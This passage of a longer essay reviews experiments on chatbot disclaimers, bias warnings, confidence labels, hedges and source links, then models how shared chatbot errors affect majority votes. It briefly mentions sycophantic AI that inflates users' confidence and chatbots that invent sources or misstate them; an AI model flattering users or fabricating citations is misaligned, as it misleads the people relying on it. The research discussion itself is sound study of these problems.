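The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how it affected them may be smaller than the title implies. The explicit banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. The experiment rules out a large benefit, but its margin of error still allows for an effect of 0.15, the size Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. They also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce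 the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

### Reminders inside the reply

Two experiments from the University of Toronto had more encouraging results for disclaimers. In both, the disclaimer appeared in the chatbot's reply instead of elsewhere on the page.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students on a database course a chatbot tutor in the spring of 2024. The students answered a hard one-mark question alone and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. For about half of them, each reply ended with a reminder to check the information. The tutor handled the question badly, and students' scores fell after they used it, by an average of 0.05 of a mark with the reminders and 0.14 without them.

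The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers added the reminders through an instruction in the tutor's hidden prompt, which may have changed the rest of its advice. Because that advice was mostly poor, the study can't show whether the reminders would also have discouraged students from following good advice.

Many of the students instead wanted a reliable tutor, or at least citations to make its answers easier to check, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility. Several said they would trust the tutor because their instructor had approved it. If voters reason the same way, a chatbot on a county's website could gain more trust from the county's name than it loses from a disclaimer.

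The second experiment, reported in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), included good advice as well as bad. In it, 400 US adults answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly good or bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer.

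To see whether people had become more discerning or just warier, the researchers calculated a ratio:

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of helpful advice that people follow}}{\text{share of unhelpful advice that people follow}}$$

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. In the invented example of 1,000 chatbot answers, the ratio would be 1 for the notice that made users warier of every answer and about 1.9 for the signal that helped them pick out errors.

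Most of the interventions made people rely less on the advice without making them clearly better at choosing when to follow it. The exception was the reminder, which improved the ratio on the logic questions (p = 0.04) by reducing both overreliance and underreliance. When people estimated the beans in a jar, the reminder made them give the advice less weight but didn't improve the ratio. A plausible explanation is that participants could act on the reminder only in the logic task, because they could reread the question and test the argument but couldn't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

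This result is more favourable to disclaimers than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they describe the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. It is still fragile, because the researchers compared three interventions with no intervention on two tasks and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. With six independent tests, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck. The reminder also didn't significantly change how many logic questions people finally got right.

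Voters may benefit less than the participants did. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions that people either know or don't know, and a registration deadline is that kind of question. Their participants had also worked out an answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a date usually has nothing to compare it with. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

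### Naming the weak spots

A warning can be more useful if it tells people which questions a system tends to get wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three kinds of task. Describing the situations in which an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and make better decisions about when to rely on it.

A description of the system's weak spots could let Ann pick out the more doubtful answers, as Ben did. For an election chatbot, the description might be that it often misses recent changes in the law and does worse in Spanish.

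Someone has to find a flaw before users can be warned about it, and the warning must be updated when the system changes. Companies can also fix some flaws once they know about them. There is little point in warning Arizona voters that a chatbot gives the wrong signature deadline if the company could correct that answer. Warnings are more useful for classes of error that persist, such as errors about recently changed rules.

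Other disclosures explain a limitation without helping people tell which answers are reliable. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some received only basic information about the system. Others saw examples in which it was confident, unsure or both. The last group saw both kinds of example and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result for the same mole. Everyone then rated 15 of the system's predictions.

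The researchers measured calibration by comparing participants' trust with several indicators of how well the system performed. After they allowed for differences between participants, learning about the limitation had no significant effect on overall trust in the system. It did affect the ratings people gave for individual cases, but only on some of the indicators, and mainly compared with the group that received the least information. Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

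Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered much more than what they had read beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration scores for case-by-case trust, and the information they read accounted for about 3%. But part of that difference comes from how calibration is measured. If everyone trusted every prediction at 70%, a person whose set was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and someone whose set was 50% accurate would be off by 20 points, even though neither had learned anything from the cases. The gap was much smaller in the trust ratings themselves, where the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the information for 5.4%.

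The disclosure also gave participants little to act on. They knew that small changes to a photograph could mislead the system, but not whether this had happened in any of their 15 cases. A voter who read that language models work by predicting text would be in a similar position.

Even long training in the flaws of AI doesn't make people immune to them. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given one without. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

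### Accusations of bias

One kind of warning does clearly affect how much a chatbot influences people. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 US adults who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six issues. Some thought, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to make anything up, then tried to change each person's mind in three exchanges.

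Beforehand, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read an even-handed warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not the final word. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this group also read facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about the million dollars he gave to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

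| What people read before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. It also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. The even-handed warning had no detectable effect.

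The transcripts help explain this. People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more. They were still paying attention and showed no sign of dismissing the chatbot out of hand. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message gave people a partisan reason to defend what they already believed, so their doubts led them to argue against ChatGPT rather than check whether it was right.

An accusation of bias may discredit accurate answers along with inaccurate ones. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it mostly kept views that economists reject. Readers who think the economists are wrong about rent control will judge that case differently. ChatGPT didn't argue for a falsehood in any group, so the experiment can't show whether the accusation would have protected people from false claims. If the accusation weakened every answer's influence by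 the same 28%, and 86 of a chatbot's 100 answers were right, the lost influence would equal that of about 24 correct answers and 4 incorrect ones.

The researchers turned both Republicans and Democrats against the same chatbot by showing them different selections of genuine photographs and facts. A politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters could do the same. Researchers have found some political slant in language models, so a ban on mentioning bias would hide a real flaw. A fairer disclosure would describe how large the slant is and on which subjects it appears, but this experiment didn't test one.

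The effect might be weaker for practical questions, because a voter has less reason to defend her belief about when registration closes than her view of immigration. But the strongest message also slightly lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots, so some of the damage could extend to nonpartisan questions.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

In the sycophancy experiment, the explicit banners reduced people's stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. A company that added such a banner would risk losing users without clearly protecting those who stayed. Blanchard and colleagues add that marketing can undo a disclaimer, because an organization that promotes its chatbot as reliable invites people to treat the answers as already checked.

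The best evidence of how warnings change over time comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers that made clear the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

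The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell to 1.05% in 2025. That figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Those average about 10%, mostly because Google's Gemini still gave many disclaimers.

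How a study defines a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did count such referrals, and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on back pain and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question, while Sharma and colleagues had found them in 1.8% of answers from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions. So explicit statements that a chatbot is not a doctor had nearly disappeared from the answers of early 2025 models,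 but other forms of caution remained, and disclaimers may have returned in some newer models.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers declined. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks companies may be dropping them to win trust and increase use. Companies may also have judged that better models needed fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers on medical images, but those models also tended to be newer, so accuracy may not be the cause.

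Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the case is. They argue that patients may otherwise mistake fluent text for clinician-approved advice. Pataranutaporn thinks companies that count on users to judge the answers free themselves of the obligation to give correct ones. His point supports the proposal only in part, because a restored disclaimer would disclose the risk but still leave patients to judge the answers.

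The main argument against blanket disclaimers is that they don't help people identify the bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found that, in fictional eye emergencies, how often a case drew disclaimers from DeepSeek R1 had almost no correlation with how often it drew potentially harmful answers. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots applied medical disclaimers inconsistently, and expressed doubt that this improves either trust or health. Putting a disclaimer on every answer would remove the inconsistency, but patients would probably learn to skip it. Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers without testing whether they changed what patients did, and the experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect a large effect.

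Their proposal to vary the wording with the seriousness of the case is more promising. Under the checking rule, people need to know what they could lose as well as how likely an error is. A chatbot that can't tell whether its answer is wrong may still recognize that chest pain is more dangerous than a mild rash. It can say so and tell the user whom to call, which makes checking easier. If a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against a refused housing benefit, the chatbot could likewise tell her that she may lose the chance to appeal if she misses the deadline, and that the date is printed on her decision letter.

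## Confidence labels, hedges and sources on individual answers

A tenant who asks a chatbot for an appeal deadline may know what she could lose by missing it, but she doesn't know how likely the chatbot's date is to be wrong. A confidence label, a hedge or a link beside the date could help her judge that. How much it helps depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, and on how she responds to the signal.

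### What a model's confidence reveals

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that developers have reduced fabrication mainly by getting more facts into their models, and much less by improving the models' ability to recognize which facts they lack. The argument concerns short factual questions that a model answers from memory. On these, a model's confidence can match its accuracy on average, as Ann's did, without showing which answers are wrong.

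Researchers often use the AUROC, which Steyvers and colleagues call the AUC, to measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher score. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.71, the wrong answer has the higher score in 29% of such pairs.

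To show the effect of this overlap, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Correct answers tended to get higher confidence scores, and the scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC was only 0.71. If a model refused to answer whenever its confidence fell below a cutoff, it could reduce its wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, but its correct answers would fall from 75 to 36, a loss of 52%. It would refuse the other 59 questions, and about one in eight of the answers it still gave would be wrong.

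With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of around 0.95, which is higher than Yona and colleagues found for any method on this kind of question. Some of the results they review come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may do better. Two sets of scores with the same AUROC can also lose different shares of correct answers, so they want developers to publish the whole trade-off instead of a single number.

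A voter loses little when an AI system refuses to answer but links to the right official page, and more when no official page answers the question.

### Hedging instead of refusing

Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and include a confidence level. Suppose it assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it refuses to answer all 100, users lose 60 correct answers. If it states them without hedging, users get 40 errors presented as facts. If it hedges, users get the 60 correct answers along with a reason to check.

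The hedges have to vary with the model's confidence in each answer, or they would be no better than a general warning. Yona and colleagues call this match between wording and confidence *faithful uncertainty*. They measure a model's confidence in an answer *A* by asking the same question another *k* times:

$$\text{confidence}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of repeat answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

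They compare this with how likely a reader would think the answer was to be true, going only by its wording. In practice, another language model makes that estimate. A response is faithful if the two numbers are close.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Each date contradicted the other two, so by this measure the model's confidence in any of them was zero. A faithful answer would have included a hedge marking the date as a guess. Such hedges could expose many fabricated dates, but they would probably miss the outdated Arizona signature deadline, because a model that has learned the old rule is likely to repeat it every time. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them.

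That is a serious gap for voters, since recent changes in the law caused many of the worst errors in ISD's audit. Hedges that accurately reflect the chatbot's uncertainty could even make such errors more convincing, because users who have learned to rely on them may assume that an answer without a hedge is safe.

Yona and colleagues also propose redefining hallucinations as confident errors, so a false answer with a suitable hedge would no longer count as one. But a voter who ignores the hedge on a made-up deadline can still miss the real one.

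Some argue that a model with web search still needs to recognize its own uncertainty, because it has to decide when to search and how much to trust what it finds. But a model that searches only when it is uncertain won't check an outdated rule it is confident about. For questions about voting law or benefits, a company might do better to make the model search every time, even though many of the searches would be unnecessary.

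Today's models are far from faithful uncertainty. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the wording perfectly matches the model's confidence and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Training can also backfire if developers teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer, because the model learns to express false doubt.

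Some researchers argue that a model's hedges can in principle be made to match its confidence, because that confidence, unlike the truth of its answers, can be computed from the model itself. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that reasoning training alone did not bring their wording closer to their confidence. Three ways of estimating confidence also gave different results for the same text. If a model has no single level of confidence, developers will have to decide which measure the hedges should match.

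### "I'm not sure, but…"

Early evidence on how people respond to hedges is encouraging. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. One group saw them without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

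| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate overall, but the AI system was wrong half the time.

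The researchers placed the hedges at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. The gain therefore can't have come from hedges that pointed to the errors. The hedges probably made people more careful. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The experiment shows that a hedge can prompt people to check, but it doesn't test faithful uncertainty.

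The study suggests why it matters which answers get hedges. When an answer was hedged, people in the first-person group were about 8 percentage points more accurate if the AI was wrong, and 3 or 4 points less accurate if it was right. These differences come from an exploratory analysis and may be partly due to chance. If they held for Ben's 100 answers, hedging the 20 doubtful ones, half of which are right, would raise accuracy on them by two or three points. Hedging the other 80, of which 95% are right, would lower accuracy on those by about as much.

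The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for answers without hedges, but the impersonal hedge did not. People who saw the impersonal hedge were more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting information, and less likely to blame the system. A company worried about losing users therefore has a reason to choose the impersonal hedge, even though it works less well.

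More detailed signals did worse in a later experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 US graduates eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

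None of the signals significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. The shaded words raised how often people agreed with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With the diagram, people opened links for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram let people judge the answer without outside help, but people's own answers were no more accurate.

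These results don't rule out better signals. The researchers kept the model's often overconfident estimates because they wanted to test signals that developers can produce now. Word probabilities are also a flawed measure of accuracy, because a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing or assign a high probability to a false date.

### High and low confidence

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of confidence labels. It combines eight interviews, a survey and an experiment, all in the United States. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot, and the other two are at the University of Copenhagen.

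In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 adults who used AI at least once a month, about eight in ten had noticed inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health (79%) or legal matters (77%). The figure was 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-playing.

Almost everyone checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 (1.4%) said they always did, compared with 38% of Ryser's participants. They mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. About 39% said they checked when the stakes were high, and 52% said they checked before passing information on to others. More than 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate.

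The experiment gives little support for that confidence. In June 2025, 5,151 AI users each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated a block's acceleration or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one, such as advice to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

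The screenshots also differed in what came with the answer: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing. Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence with both correct and incorrect answers.

People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and incorrect answers at 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would be an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Confidence signals made a similarly small difference, with ratings averaging 3.77 when the signal was high and 3.62 when it was low. A "high confidence" label on an incorrect answer could therefore raise its rating about as much as the error lowered it. But even a perfectly accurate label, shown once, might not change people's minds much.

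Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust in the chatbot's responses fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Warren and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Some of the difference is reasonable, because most people already thought the answer was fairly accurate and so learned more from finding out it was wrong than from finding out it was right.

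The paper also concludes that labels should err on the side of caution, because a confident error damages trust more than needless doubt about a correct answer. But most of that damage came from the error rather than the confidence signal. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Too many low-confidence labels could also lead people to reject correct answers. The experiment didn't measure this, since it only recorded opinions about one screenshot and nobody had to act on the answer.

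After people learned the truth, the type of signal no longer significantly affected their trust. But outside an experiment, a voter usually sees only the answer and its label, because nobody tells her whether the deadline in the answer was right.

### What "85% confident" and "very likely" mean

The interviews suggest one reason labels have such small effects. All eight people wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

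Each reading leads to a different decision. If "85%" is the chance that a deadline is right, and a check takes five minutes and catches nine errors in ten, a voter following the checking rule would check whenever an error would waste more than about 37 minutes. A voter who thinks the system has already checked won't check at all. Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 show that the number needs an explanation, though they can't show how common each reading is.

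Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages earned the least trust, significantly less than the plain labels. This may be because "30%" looks worse than "low confidence".

Verbal hedges can mislead readers when a model's use of them doesn't match their ordinary meaning. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychology studies to collect the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases, then fitted values for how often a model is right when it uses each one. People put "very likely" at about 85%, but the fitted value for GPT-4o on a set of science questions was about 36%. A reader who took the phrase in its ordinary sense would therefore expect about one in seven of those answers to be wrong, when nearly two in three were. For "almost certain," the figures were 92% and 68%.

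Those values are rough. GPT-4o is an old model, and the method gave "likely" a value of zero, which is hard to believe and may be because few answers contained the word. The phrases still carried some information, since Duan and colleagues could use the ordinary human values to predict better than chance which answers were right in seven of eight combinations of model and subject.

People could still learn what a model's hedges mean if it used them consistently, even in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models by calculating the average confidence behind each phrase. For GPT-5, that average was off by 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other kinds. A voter who learned what "probably" meant in answers about polling hours might therefore misread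 it in answers about benefits.

The models were more consistent in how they ranked phrases than in how much confidence they assigned to each one, but much of that consistency came from distinguishing hedged sentences from unhedged ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Readers may therefore learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from the exact wording of the hedge.

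Software could choose wording that better conveys a model's confidence. Different readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. The system that Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* corrects a model's confidence using questions with known answers, finds phrases that usually convey the corrected level, and rewrites the answer with them. It improved calibration by up to 58%, but the study used language models to rate how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so a test with human readers is still needed. The correction also keeps confidence scores in the same order, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still do so.

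### Links that nobody opens

A reader can follow a link to the evidence without relying on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Interviewees told Warren and colleagues that links served as proof, and one said they made it look as if the chatbot had done research. But a reader who doesn't open the link knows only that the chatbot cited a page.

Participants in Warren's experiment saw a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. Answers with source icons alone still got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, though the lead over the other versions wasn't statistically significant. The icons appeared with both right and wrong answers, so any increase in trust was unrelated to the evidence.

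People may also think they have read a source when they have only seen its title. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who were given AI answers said they had relied on their own reading of the links for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some of the gap may be due to inaccurate reporting, but one participant assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it.

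Titles can mislead, since a page called "Voter registration deadlines" may give a different date from the chatbot's answer, or last year's date. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research showing that chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them, and one of their interviewees had followed links to websites that didn't exist. A broken link can alert someone who clicks on it, as it did for some of Villavicencio's participants. The website behind ChatGPT's error about Burke County was worse, because anyone who opened it would have found the same error.

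The number of links is also a poor guide to an answer's accuracy, though in ISD's audit the lack of any source was a clear warning sign. A chatbot could tell users when it hasn't searched, which doesn't require it to estimate its own confidence.

Most of Warren's interviewees wanted links that were easy to find, tied to particular claims and accompanied by a passage from the source. A quoted passage would let a voter compare the two dates without leaving the chat. The software should copy the passage from the page, because a model writing it from memory could fabricate it too. Showing the page's date might also reveal that a rule the model states with full confidence is old.

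### Which signal suits which question

The signal with the best evidence for a deadline, a fee or a polling place is a link to the official page. In the Theta experiment, links without explanations helped people accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, even though most participants never opened one. Those links led to real, relevant pages, so the result doesn't extend to links that a chatbot has chosen badly. Adding excerpts from the page should make the signal stronger, but the evidence for excerpts so far is mainly that people say they want them.

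First-person hedges have the best evidence for making people pause. They suit questions that a system often gets wrong, such as those about a recently changed rule, and questions with no single official page to consult. A company could add them to all questions of a type that audits have found difficult, which would also cover some errors that the model makes confidently. On easy questions, they would probably do more harm than good.

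Numerical confidence scores have worked better in narrower systems than in chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores helped people use AI to classify the sentiment of texts and answer questions. In chatbots, the scores may be most useful within the system, where a low one could trigger a web search or a referral without users having to interpret "85%". Shading individual words is the hardest to justify, because it made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

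All three experiments on hedges and confidence signals used medical questions, and only Warren's included any others. Voters may react differently when an AI says "I'm not sure" about a candidate they already dislike.

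## What misplaced trust does to democratic deliberation

A voter who believes a false registration deadline mostly harms herself. But when citizens repeat what chatbots tell them, errors can also affect people who never consulted one. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its library, and a resident asks a chatbot how much the library costs to run. If the chatbot fabricates a figure and she quotes it at the public meeting, her neighbours may spend the evening arguing about a number unrelated to the library's actual costs.

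To deliberate at the meeting, residents need to share some facts, give reasons that others can challenge, and change their minds when a challenge succeeds. Too much trust in chatbots mainly threatens the shared facts, while too little makes people harder to correct, because a resident who dislikes the true figure can dismiss it as something a machine made up.

### From fabrication to lost agency

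The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argues that AI endangers democracy by weakening citizens' *epistemic agency*, the control they have over how they form and revise their beliefs. That paper mostly concerns social media and faked videos. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, extends the argument to language models. It runs roughly as follows:

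1. Language models present falsehoods in a form that makes them look true.
2. People adopt many of these falsehoods without checking them.
3. Someone who forms beliefs this way has less control over them.
4. Citizens need that control in order to vote and deliberate.
5. Fabrication therefore weakens democracy.

The evidence for step 1 is good, since chatbots usually state false answers as fluently as true ones. But developers also train language models to be accurate, so Coeckelbergh goes too far when he says the models are made to be convincing without any aim of producing the truth. He acknowledges that developers generally want true output. Step 2 is right about many people. In the experiments on checking, participants accepted a large share of wrong answers, though a substantial minority looked up every question.

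Step 3 is harder to defend. Everyone learns most of what they know about politics from other people, and a resident who gets the library's budget from a newspaper hasn't lost control of her beliefs. She also exercises control if she considers what is at stake when deciding which of a chatbot's answers to accept and which to check. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that a Google search or a person's bad advice can cause the same problem, but he thinks chatbots make it worse by encouraging users to accept the output.

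*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot tutor. When more of the chatbot's text was explanation, users tended to become more confident, and part of that increase didn't depend on whether they showed signs of reflecting on it. Their knowledge improved only to the extent that they showed signs of thinking the matter through. An explanation may therefore make a passive user more confident without making her better informed. But the study didn't vary the explanations at random, and it judged people's thinking from the kinds of words they typed, a crude measure.

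Step 4 depends on what democracy is for. In Joseph Schumpeter's minimal theory, citizens only choose which elite will govern them, while Jürgen Habermas wants them to reason together in open, informed debate. Coeckelbergh argues that even a bare vote requires some control over one's beliefs, because a manipulated voter isn't expressing her own view. That seems right about deliberate manipulation, but the simplest harm from accidental errors doesn't involve agency. A false registration deadline can keep a careful, independent-minded person from voting, which is bad for democracy on either theory.

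The argument is therefore strongest for contested questions that people have to reason about. It also depends on claims about what people do when they use AI, and Coeckelbergh's 2022 paper says it holds only "if and in so far" as those claims are true.

### When everyone asks the same assistant

Errors can also harm a group in a way unrelated to anyone's agency. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows how. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. It also assumes that voters make their errors independently, which is the most demanding of the conditions *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases toward certainty as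 the group grows.

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the library costs more than the town can afford, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Now suppose the residents all ask the same AI assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each resident is much better informed than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 90% of the time.

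The same problem can arise when only 20 of the 101 residents follow the assistant. If the assistant is right, the correct answer needs only 31 votes from the other 81 residents to win, which is virtually certain. If it is wrong, the correct answer needs 51 of those 81 votes, which happens about a third of the time. The overall chance that the majority is right is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.34, or about 93%.

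| Residents who follow the assistant | Average accuracy of one resident | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

Having a few people follow the assistant helps, because they know more than their neighbours and are too few to swing many votes when they are wrong. With 30 followers, the assistant's answer practically decides the outcome, even though the other 71 people have never consulted the assistant.

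The loss comes from people accepting the same wrong answer, so their ability to spot errors matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, users who saw a general notice accepted 70% of the answers, correct or not. If all 101 residents used the assistant and responded that way, most would accept a wrong answer, and the majority would still be right only 90% of the time. With the signal that cut acceptance of incorrect answers to 45%, an average of 55% of residents would reject a wrong answer, and the majority would be right about 98% of the time if residents judged independently.

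The effect on a group's decision also depends on whether the assistant gives everyone the same wrong answer. If it were wrong for a different tenth of the residents on each question, the majority would almost never be wrong. A fabrication that changes from one user to the next, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for one researcher, can hurt each person who believes it without much affecting a vote. An outdated rule is more dangerous to the group. Most of the models in ISD's audit gave the same outdated Arizona deadline, so even residents who used different chatbots could have shared the error. Coeckelbergh discusses John Wihbey's related worry about "epistemic anachronism," in which AI keeps supplying public debate with knowledge from the past.

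### Objections to the majority model

Real voters were never independent. They read the same newspapers, talk to one another and share the same misconceptions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model in which correlated errors put a ceiling on how well a majority can do, however large the group. The ceiling is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

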